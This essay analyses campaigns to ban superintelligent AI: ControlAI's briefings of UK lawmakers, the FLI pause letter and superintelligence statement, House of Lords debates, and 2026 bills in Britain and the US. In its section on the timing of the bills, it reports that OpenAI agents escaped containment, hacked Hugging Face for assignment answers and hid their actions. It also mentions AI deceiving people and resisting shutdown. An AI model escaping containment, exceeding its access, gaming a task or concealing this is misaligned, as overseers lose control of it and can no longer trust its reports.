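ControlAI, a nonprofit that wants to prevent the development of superintelligence, briefed members of the House of Commons, the House of Lords, and the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures between late 2024 and mid-May 2025. *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* (García Martínez, 2025) reports that one in three of these lawmakers publicly supported ControlAI's campaign statement.

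Some MPs and staff told the campaigners at the start that nobody would sign a statement containing the word "extinction". By February 2026, the campaign had more than 100 supporters, according to García Martínez in *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*. She had by then given 140 introductory briefings, 14 of them to staff alone.

The statement cites scientists and company leaders who want the world to prioritize reducing the risk of extinction from AI. It says that specialized AI brings benefits but superintelligent systems would compromise national and global security, and it calls for the UK to introduce "binding regulation on the most powerful AI systems". It doesn't mention a ban or describe alignment as impossible, so a politician who thought alignment was difficult but possible could sign it.

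The briefings were gloomier than the statement. García Martínez described AI systems as "grown, not built" and explained that even leading experts don't know how to stop them from deceiving people or resisting shutdown. But she also compared AI to bridges, medicines and aircraft, whose makers have to show that these products are safe before the public uses them. So her listeners heard about an alarming problem together with a familiar type of rule.

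Requiring developers to prove that a superintelligence is safe before they release it would amount to a ban if nobody could do so. In a YouGov poll for ControlAI, 87% of people in the UK wanted developers to have to prove that their systems are safe before release. Some of them would probably have been less keen on a ban.

### "What can I do about it?"

One parliamentarian interrupted García Martínez halfway through her explanation to ask, "Alright, but what can I do about it?" The parliamentarian said they could go home "very aware" and still not know what to do. In Witte's model, the parliamentarian had accepted the threat but lacked self-efficacy. García Martínez has since tried to be clearer about practical next steps and to raise them earlier in the conversation.

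Other members were defeatist about politics, saying that governments hadn't even managed to remove videos of suicides from the internet and so could hardly manage something as powerful as AI. García Martínez agreed that nobody can uninvent a technology after its release, but used this as a reason to act before superintelligence exists. Her argument doesn't show that a government could enforce a rule.

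One member saw no need to act because they believed a company's board would stop any system that posed an unacceptable risk. The objections García Martínez reports were about whether governments could act and whether they needed to. None of the reported reactions was that alignment is impossible and therefore not worth discussing.

García Martínez writes that once parliamentarians understood the issue better, the team could focus on arguing that nobody can develop superintelligence safely, so governments should prohibit it for the foreseeable future. Some supporters agreed, and in December 2025 MPs called for a prohibition in debates and articles. In January 2026, the House of Lords debated an international moratorium. But the 100 or more supporters did not sign a call for a ban, so their signatures don't show that all of them endorse one.

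By September 2026, more than 70 MPs and peers were asking the prime minister to back a bill to ban superintelligence, which the government rejected (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). Their request is a better measure of support for prohibition than the earlier signatures.

### What the sign-up rate can show

García Martínez warns that parliamentarians are polite and won't tell a visitor that a meeting was a waste of time, so she looked for actions, such as signing the statement or introducing a colleague. Signatures are stronger evidence than compliments, but everything else about the meetings, including which objections members raised, comes from her own account, and as a campaigner she has an interest in showing that her method works.

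The people she met had also chosen to meet her. The UK has more than 1,700 parliamentarians, including the Lords and the devolved legislatures, so 140 briefings reached about 8% of them. Some of the rest may have ignored her emails because they thought the subject was hopeless, and some because they were busy. Any members who had disengaged in the way Cairney's version of the theory predicts would mostly be missing from the figures.

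The sign-up rate rose over time. Miotti (2026), who heads ControlAI, reports that about half of the UK lawmakers briefed went on to support the campaign, up from a third in the first account. Better explanations may have contributed, and so may the influence of colleagues. García Martínez describes the first ten supporters as the hardest to win, and says that after 40 or 50 had signed, supporters began introducing other members. If lawmakers signed partly because a trusted colleague had, their signatures are not independent evidence about the message.

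Many supporters don't seem to have been persuaded in a meeting. By May 5, 2026, ControlAI had 125 signatories and had held just over 160 meetings. At the campaign's rate of 48.5%, those meetings would have produced about 78 signatures, so nearly 50 people would have signed without a meeting or before theirs began. This is a rough estimate because some of the meetings were follow-ups.

There was also no comparison group. ControlAI could create one by telling half of the next 200 parliamentarians it briefs that nobody knows how to align a superintelligence, and the other half that nobody ever will. Both halves would hear the same proposal, and ControlAI would count how many in each signed, how many asked a question in Parliament and how many agreed to a second meeting. With 100 people in each half, the experiment would probably detect a difference between 50% and 30%, but could easily miss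 one between 50% and 40%.

### Compared with other campaigns

A small team gathered the signatures. On the EA Forum, a site for people interested in effective altruism, lgonza and a co-author compared ControlAI with eight other British campaigns and concluded that it was among the fastest and most efficient in recent political history. They disclose their ties to ControlAI. Both belong to Torchbearer Community, which some ControlAI staff founded and which works with ControlAI, and ControlAI was able to comment on the draft.

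The table covers ControlAI and four of the eight, with yearly rates calculated from the figures in the assessment. Staff numbers are in full-time equivalents and count only those who worked on parliamentary outreach.

| Campaign | Parliamentarians signed | Per year | Staff | Per year for each member of staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI, on superintelligence | 125 in 16 months | 94 | About 3 | 31 |
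| People's Pledge, for a referendum on the EU | 87 in about 12 months | 87 | 3 to 5 | 17 to 29 |
| Zero Hour, for a climate and nature bill | 246 in about 5.5 years | 45 | 1 to 2 | 22 to 45 |
| The Big Ask, for a climate change law | 412 in 3.5 years | 118 | 10 to 20 | 6 to 12 |
| Net Zero Scrutiny Group, against climate policies | About 50 in about 3 years | 17 | 0.5 to 2 | 8 to 33 |

ControlAI was quick for a group that started without contacts in Parliament. The claim that it was efficient is less certain, since Zero Hour may have won more supporters per staff member. The campaigns also asked for different things. Most of the Big Ask's signatures were on a parliamentary motion, which is easy for an MP to sign, whereas ControlAI's supporters signed a warning about human extinction.

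This comparison makes it hard to argue that talk of extinction is too bleak for politicians to address. It is much weaker evidence on whether they will legislate. The Big Ask led to the Climate Change Act of 2008, but lgonza and the co-author acknowledge that ControlAI has no comparable result. They also can't tell how many signatories would have reached the same view through news coverage.

### From "no technical means" to a ban

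At least one senior politician has called for a ban on superintelligent AI on the grounds that there is no technical way to control it. Des Browne, a former UK defence secretary, made this argument in RUSI's *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late*, written in 2026 as he retired from the House of Lords. He recalls that before the first atomic test in 1945, some of the scientists worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. They calculated that this was extremely unlikely and went ahead. He writes that AI scientists are reporting the opposite, because they see "no technical means in sight" for controlling a system more intelligent than people.

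Browne supports banning superintelligence because nobody currently knows how to align it, though he doesn't claim that alignment is impossible. Hemesath and Wenzelburger's account of precaution would suggest this response. Browne considers the AI Security Institute important but insufficient, since research and voluntary testing can't stop anyone from building a superintelligence. He wants the UK to ban its development at home and then form a coalition of countries for a global ban.

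Browne spent much of his career on nuclear disarmament, so he was used to the idea that governments can restrict a technology together. Others may be slower to see it that way. García Martínez found that a member's background, such as an interest in environmental problems that need cooperation, affected a meeting more than the member's party did.

Some of ControlAI's supporters have proposed something more limited than a ban. In March 2026 the Labour MP Alex Sobel, with 11 co-sponsors from three parties, tabled an amendment to a cybersecurity bill. The amendment, which resembles MIRI's "off switch", would let a minister order data centers or AI systems to be shut down in an emergency that threatened large-scale harm.

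Most of these supporters are backbenchers, who can raise a subject but seldom control what the government legislates on. From late 2024 to late 2025, according to lgonza and the co-author, the AI industry had at least 530 recorded meetings with ministers about AI, while ControlAI had about one. The comparison is somewhat unfair because ControlAI had concentrated on Parliament, but with so few ministerial meetings, the briefings provide almost no evidence about how ministers respond in private to the same warning.

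## What did the 2023 pause letter and the 2025 superintelligence statement change?

Campaigners have also appealed publicly to governments by collecting signatures from scientists and celebrities. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, organized two such appeals. In March 2023, it asked AI companies to pause training their most powerful systems for six months, and none agreed. In October 2025, it called for a ban on developing superintelligence, and within a year legislators in Britain and the United States had introduced bills to ban it.

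AI became far more capable between the two requests, and several companies lost control of AI systems shortly before the bills appeared, so the bolder request did not necessarily work better.

### A pause to write rules, or a ban until scientists agree

The Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) warned that companies were racing to build systems that nobody could "understand, predict, or reliably control". It asked for a pause of at least six months in training anything more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. During the pause, companies and independent experts would write shared safety protocols, which outside auditors would check. The letter said governments should impose a moratorium if the companies didn't stop quickly.

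The signatories therefore assumed that a technical fix didn't yet exist but was within reach. In its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), the Future of Life Institute acknowledged that the wider reforms would take longer than six months and hoped a pause would help build the political will for them.

Pessimists about alignment disagreed over whether to sign the 2023 pause letter. Yampolskiy and Soares signed it, but Yudkowsky refused, writing in *Time* that it asked for too little.

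The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* is 30 words long. Its signatories want to prohibit the development of superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that developers will build it "safely and controllably". Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) reported the statement's release on October 22. Other signatories included Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump. Five Nobel laureates also signed, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65*.

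| | March 2023 letter | October 2025 statement |
|---|---|---|
| Request | Pause training above the level of GPT-4 | Prohibit the development of superintelligence |
| Who should act | AI companies first, then governments | Unspecified, but only governments can enforce a prohibition |
| Duration | At least six months | Until both conditions hold |
| The missing technical fix | Experts work on it during the pause | Scientists must agree that it exists before development resumes |
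| What developers give up at once | Larger models | Little, if superintelligence is still some way off |

People can sign the 2025 statement without deciding whether alignment is possible, because the ban would stay in place if scientists never reached the required consensus. The statement also requires public support, so a technical fix alone would not be enough to lift the ban.

The 2025 statement's limit is harder to apply in practice, though. In 2023 companies could compare a planned model with GPT-4, at least roughly, by the amount of computation it needed. Nobody has seen a superintelligence, so a company could keep improving its models without knowing that it was about to build one.

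### What governments did after the 2023 letter

On April 17, 2023, soon after the pause letter appeared, twelve members of the European Parliament who were working on the EU's AI law replied with their own open letter. They found parts of the original alarmist but shared its main concern. They asked the US president and the head of the European Commission to call a summit on very powerful AI.

The pause also came up at a US Senate hearing in May. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told senators that the company was not training GPT-5 and had no plans to start within six months. He thought audits and safety standards mattered more than a pause. So OpenAI was doing some of what the signatories wanted without having agreed to a pause. Elon Musk, who had signed the letter, announced a new AI company, xAI, that July.

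At the end of May, the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Altman and other company leaders signed it, which was easier than signing the pause letter because it didn't ask them to stop anything. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, quoted it in her annual speech to the European Parliament that September.

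Eight days after the extinction statement, the British government announced a summit, which it held at Bletchley Park in November. There, the EU and 28 countries, including the United States and China, agreed that the most advanced AI could cause catastrophic harm, but they set no limit on its development. A few days earlier, President Biden had ordered companies to report their largest training runs to the US government. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025.

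The EU passed a law, but the European Commission had proposed it in April 2021, before ChatGPT existed. During negotiations in 2023, the European Parliament added duties for developers of the large models behind chatbots. That November, France, Germany and Italy resisted binding rules for these models. The law negotiators agreed on in December contains no pause.

It is hard to say how much of this the letter caused. ChatGPT had come out four months earlier and was already making politicians pay attention to AI. Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT within days of the letter's publication, but for unrelated privacy reasons.

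The signatories had asked for much more than a pause, including new regulators, audits, tracking of large pools of computing power, and public money for safety research. Governments did some of these things. A long list of requests lets officials respond without doing the hardest thing on it, so the extra proposals may have helped safety policy while making the pause easier to ignore.

Companies later accepted a conditional version of a pause. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 of them promised not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below limits that each company would set for itself.

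### Two debates in the House of Lords

In January 2026, three months after the superintelligence statement, the House of Lords discussed a ban twice. On January 8, Lord Fairfax asked the government to prevent the development of superintelligence in the UK and to champion an international agreement prohibiting it, according to Parallel Parliament (2026), a site that republishes parliamentary records. On January 29, the Labour peer Lord Hunt of Kings Heath asked ministers what plans they had to propose an international moratorium.

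Ten members spoke in the second debate before the minister replied. By a rough count of the speeches on Parallel Parliament (2026), five supported a moratorium and five opposed one or thought it unachievable for now.

Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, argued most directly from the lack of a technical fix, saying that "no method exists to contain or control smarter-than-human AI systems". Ministers wanted to regulate how people use AI, but he thought this would fail with a superintelligence because people would already have lost control of it. He concluded that the government had to restrict development.

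The Bishop of Hereford also wanted a moratorium to last until machines could have wisdom and love as well as intelligence, and until people could shut them down safely. Lord Strasburger called a moratorium and binding international regulation the only hope, however hard they would be to agree on and enforce.

Most of the doubters objected to the proposed moratorium. Baroness Neville-Jones, a Conservative, thought it highly desirable but impossible in the short term while Trump was president. Lord Tarassenko thought nobody could enforce it, and suggested a commission on ethics and a consultation on compulsory safety testing. Lord Markham, also a Conservative, feared that a one-sided halt would let North Korea or al-Qaeda build superintelligence first.

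Two of these five put their hopes in a technical fix. Markham thought there was probably no limit to what should be spent on checking that models are aligned and on finding out whether "kill switches" are possible. Lord Patel said controlling such machines could not be beyond human ingenuity. People who reject a ban may find it easier to believe in a technical fix, much as the experiments on solution aversion suggest. However, two speeches are very little evidence for this.

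None of the ten argued that the problem was too hopeless to discuss, but members who had given up on the subject would probably have stayed away, as with ControlAI's briefings.

The minister, Baroness Lloyd of Effra, answered that existing regulators would oversee most AI at the point of use. She pointed to the AI Security Institute, which had tested more than 30 models, and to its fund for alignment research. She said the government was prepared to take further action but would not speculate about legislation. The debate ended without a vote, as debates of this type always do.

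### The British bill

On September 8, 2026, Labour MP Alex Sobel, who had proposed emergency shutdown powers in March, introduced a bill to ban superintelligence. UK Parliament (2026) lists it as a Ten Minute Rule motion, which gives a backbencher a few minutes to argue for a new law. ControlAI, the group that had been briefing parliamentarians, drafted the text, according to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*.

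ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* would ban developing, deploying or operating a superintelligence in the UK and give the government powers to monitor and control AI development. In a PoliticsHome article, Sobel argued that nobody could control a superintelligence built with today's methods. He used this claim, that no technical fix exists now, to support prohibition. He also wanted international talks to start soon because he thought delay would increase the threat.

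On September 11, more than 70 MPs and peers wrote to Prime Minister Andy Burnham in support of the bill. They included 15 former ministers and a former head of the civil service, as Stan reports. The signatories also asked Burnham to use the UK's presidency of the G20 group of large economies in 2027 to pursue an international agreement.

The government refused to back the bill. But it was "exploring" narrower measures on national security risks, according to Figueiredo (*UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*, 2026). A month later, according to Breese, the government was still struggling to agree on how far its AI rules should go.

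The bill's second reading, normally the first debate on a bill's principles, was due on Friday, November 13. News outlets do not appear to have reported any debate or vote on it that day. It would not be unusual for the bill to have gone undebated, because MPs discuss backbenchers' bills on only a few Fridays a year, and Ten Minute Rule bills come far down the list.

Five days later, Davies (2026), in *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI*, described a debate led by Lake, a Plaid Cymru MP, as the first on that subject. That suggests MPs had not debated Sobel's bill, although Davies may have used "first" loosely. Mansfield (2026), in *Ben Lake to call for restrictions on advanced AI in Commons debate*, reported that Lake had also been due to call for limits on superintelligence in the Commons on October 26.

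A British backbencher's bill has little chance of becoming law unless the government gives it time or at least doesn't oppose it, so a date for its second reading is weak evidence that it is on the decision agenda. Sobel's bill made ministers say where they stood on a ban, but did not bring them close to adopting one.

### The American bill

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced their bill on September 3, 2026, and unveiled it on September 23. It would permanently ban superintelligence and pause development of other advanced AI until a new federal department had written safety rules. After that, developers would have to submit plans before starting work and get approval before releasing a system to the public, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

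The temporary pause resembles the 2023 request, since development could resume once there were rules. The permanent ban goes further than the 2025 statement, whose signatories would lift the prohibition if both their conditions were met. A permanent ban makes most sense to people who think alignment is impossible, or that nobody should build a superintelligence even if they could align it. But Congress could repeal it like any other law, so the difference may matter less in practice.

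In their summary of *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar propose up to 20 years in prison for individuals and a "corporate death penalty" for companies. They compare the prison terms to those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. The new department would also supervise the destruction of any superintelligence.

Some employees of AI companies endorsed the bill. One of them, the OpenAI researcher Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, said superintelligence could go "extremely right or extremely wrong", so at least one supporter wanted a ban without thinking disaster was certain. But Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, thought the bill was unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress that had struggled to agree on much milder AI rules. The bill lapses if Congress doesn't pass it before the session ends in early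 January 2027.

Some people who worry about superintelligence did not support the proposal either. Brendan Steinhauser, who heads the Alliance for Secure AI, praised the sponsors for taking the subject seriously but wanted "a more measured approach". Casar said that others, including people in the industry, objected to a compulsory American pause without an international agreement.

President Trump was a larger obstacle. The day before the sponsors unveiled the bill, he told the United Nations General Assembly that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI and that "whoever wins superintelligence wins". He was treating superintelligence as a prize, not neglecting it. Treating it as a prize makes sense only if the winner can control it. To persuade him to accept a ban, someone would have to make him doubt that the winner could control it, or convince him that China would stop too.

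In November, Reuters reported that Trump didn't mind guardrails if they didn't leave the United States far behind China. Later that month, according to Bloomberg, he told foreign leaders that his government opposed "any form of robust regulation".

The European Commission was trying to loosen the EU's AI rules. Four weeks after the superintelligence statement, it proposed delaying the requirements for high-risk uses of AI by up to 16 months. The proposal suggests that the Commission had priorities other than a new prohibition, though it was not a response to the statement, since the delayed requirements cover matters such as hiring and credit scoring.

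### Would the ban cover AI that people already use?

The Future of Life Institute describes superintelligence as AI that can significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. The definition in Sanders and Casar's summary is much broader, including systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of domains or tasks and systems that someone could easily modify to do so. A separate part of the definition covers AI capable of planning and carrying out the disempowerment of humanity.

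Whether an AI system matches humans depends on which humans the sponsors mean. A current system that can write software, translate contracts and pass medical exams arguably matches an average person across a broad range of tasks, but it might not match a leading expert in every field. A court could reach opposite conclusions about the same system depending on which comparison it used.

The bill also bans systems with "precursor" traits that could lead to superintelligence. In November 2026, Del Schlangen objected in the libertarian magazine Reason that this would outlaw AI already in use. The six traits include the ability to automate or greatly accelerate AI research and the ability to get around restrictions and hack into computers. The sponsors' press release had described existing models as having both abilities.

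Schlangen also pointed out that the criminal penalties apply to reckless violations as well as intentional ones. That is serious if developers can't tell which systems the ban covers.

Casar told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI and that he was excited about possible medical breakthroughs. This answers the fear of a ban on every chatbot and diagnostic tool, but not Schlangen's point about the most capable current models. The new department would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, so a developer might be able to make an existing model legal. But on Schlangen's reading, merely possessing a system with a listed trait would break the law, so developers would need some protection while they made the changes.

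The sponsors could also accept the objection. If they think the best current systems are already too dangerous, covering those systems is the purpose of the bill. But the bill would then take away products that people now use, and its supporters could no longer argue that a ban on superintelligence would leave existing users no worse off.

Casar has suggested a narrower "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, in which AI designs better AI that then designs its own successor. He thought it might attract Republicans. But Schlangen notes that the original bill uses the term "recursive self-improvement" only once and never defines it.

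A definition would be difficult to write because AI already helps with AI research. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as models had between March 2024 and October 2025. It attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research. Legislators would have to decide how much help from AI is too much. The proposed UN treaty on human cloning failed over a similar question about what to ban.

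### What the sponsors cited

Citations can miss a letter's influence on legislators or suggest influence where there was none, but they are still a useful place to start. The clearest example is a different bill that Sanders introduced on March 25, 2026. It would stop companies from building or upgrading AI data centers until Congress had passed laws on AI safety, jobs and the centers' effects on electricity bills and the environment.

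The findings in the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) quote both appeals, including several sentences from the pause letter. So the 2023 letter, which had not produced a pause, became supporting evidence for a moratorium. Kingdon might have called this softening up. But the findings also quote many executives, mostly about AI replacing workers, and a senator who already wants a moratorium will look for quotations that support one.

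| Speech or document in 2026 | Cites either appeal? | Says AI is beyond human control? | Cites an incident? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lord Hunt, January 29 | No | Warns that people could lose control | No |
| Baroness Foster, January 29 | Yes, the 2025 statement | No | Yes, a cyberattack that used an Anthropic model |
| Lord Clement-Jones, January 29 | Not by name | Yes, of future systems | Yes, cyber espionage that used AI |
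| Sanders's data center bill, March 25 | Yes, both | No, except as a risk in its quotations | No |
| Sanders and Casar's announcement, September 3 | No | Yes, of current systems | Yes, several |

Foster told peers that 800 prominent figures and more than 100,000 other people had signed the statement. The Future of Life Institute hoped people would use it this way. The institute wanted to create "common knowledge" of the opposition to superintelligence, meaning that people would know others shared their concern. A politician who fears seeming eccentric can then mention a ban and point to the signatories.

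Clement-Jones instead cited the Global Call for AI Red Lines, a September 2025 appeal for international limits on dangerous AI. But he described its demands in words almost identical to the October statement's, so he may have confused the two, and the statement's wording may have spread more widely than its name.

In *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, published by Senator Bernie Sanders' office, the sponsors mentioned neither the 2023 letter nor the 2025 statement. They justified the bill instead by saying that AI systems had recently escaped control at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, and that all three companies had earlier promised to stop or pause development if they couldn't make it safe. The sponsors said their bill would hold the companies to those promises.

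### Why did both bills appear in September 2026?

The incidents best explain the timing. In July, more than 1,000 OpenAI agents escaped containment during a safety exercise. They then hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, to find the answers to their assignment, according to Axios's *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). They also tried to hide what they were doing. Sanders's office said OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover the breach.

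But legislators can respond to the same incidents with very different policies. On the day Sanders and Casar announced their ban, two other members of Congress, a Democrat and a Republican, introduced the Stop Rogue AI Act. It would have a federal agency publish voluntary guidelines on using AI agents safely, Common Dreams reported. In Kingdon's terms, the incidents may have opened a policy window, which some legislators used to propose a ban that campaigners had already prepared.

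The British record supports this account because backing for action on superintelligence was growing before July. Sobel (2025) argued for regulation in *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation*, on December 15, 2025. ControlAI's list of parliamentary supporters was also long by May 2026, but its briefings began about a year before the superintelligence statement, so the statement can't have started that campaign either.

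Company leaders had also begun to talk about slowing down. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said at the World Economic Forum in January 2026 that he would support a pause if every other company and country joined. Hunt and Foster quoted him in the Lords, and Sanders's March bill cites similar remarks by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (Barrett, 2026) reports that by September, technology executives were urging the United Nations to act.

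These remarks may have helped the bills more than the signatures did. A legislator who proposes a pause usually has to answer the charge that it would ruin an industry, which is easier when the industry's leaders say they would accept one. But the leaders set a condition that nobody had met, so they were not endorsing a ban in only one country.

Resignations explain less about the timing of the bills, because staff had been leaving AI companies over safety for years. Jan Leike, for example, resigned from OpenAI in May 2024, saying that safety had taken "a backseat to shiny products". Former employees can give legislators credible inside evidence, and some gave it to a parliamentary committee in October 2026, but that was a month after both bills appeared.

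American politicians also had elections to think about. Sanders and Casar unveiled their bill six weeks before the midterms. Wu (2026), in *Progressive Democrats push superintelligence ban*, reported that progressives wanted possible presidential candidates to take up the issue, and quoted Sanders as saying that candidates "have got to start talking about it now". Even a bill that can't pass may help get them to do so.

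The 2025 statement probably made a ban easier to propose by giving politicians short, respectable wording, but it was one influence among several. The British bill could well have appeared without it, since ControlAI was already campaigning. The American bill is harder to judge. Sanders wanted to halt data center construction before the July incidents, but that is a different policy from banning superintelligence. Dated drafts from his office would help. If his staff were already writing the ban in June, the escaped agents can't have been the source of the idea, though they may still have led him to introduce it in September.
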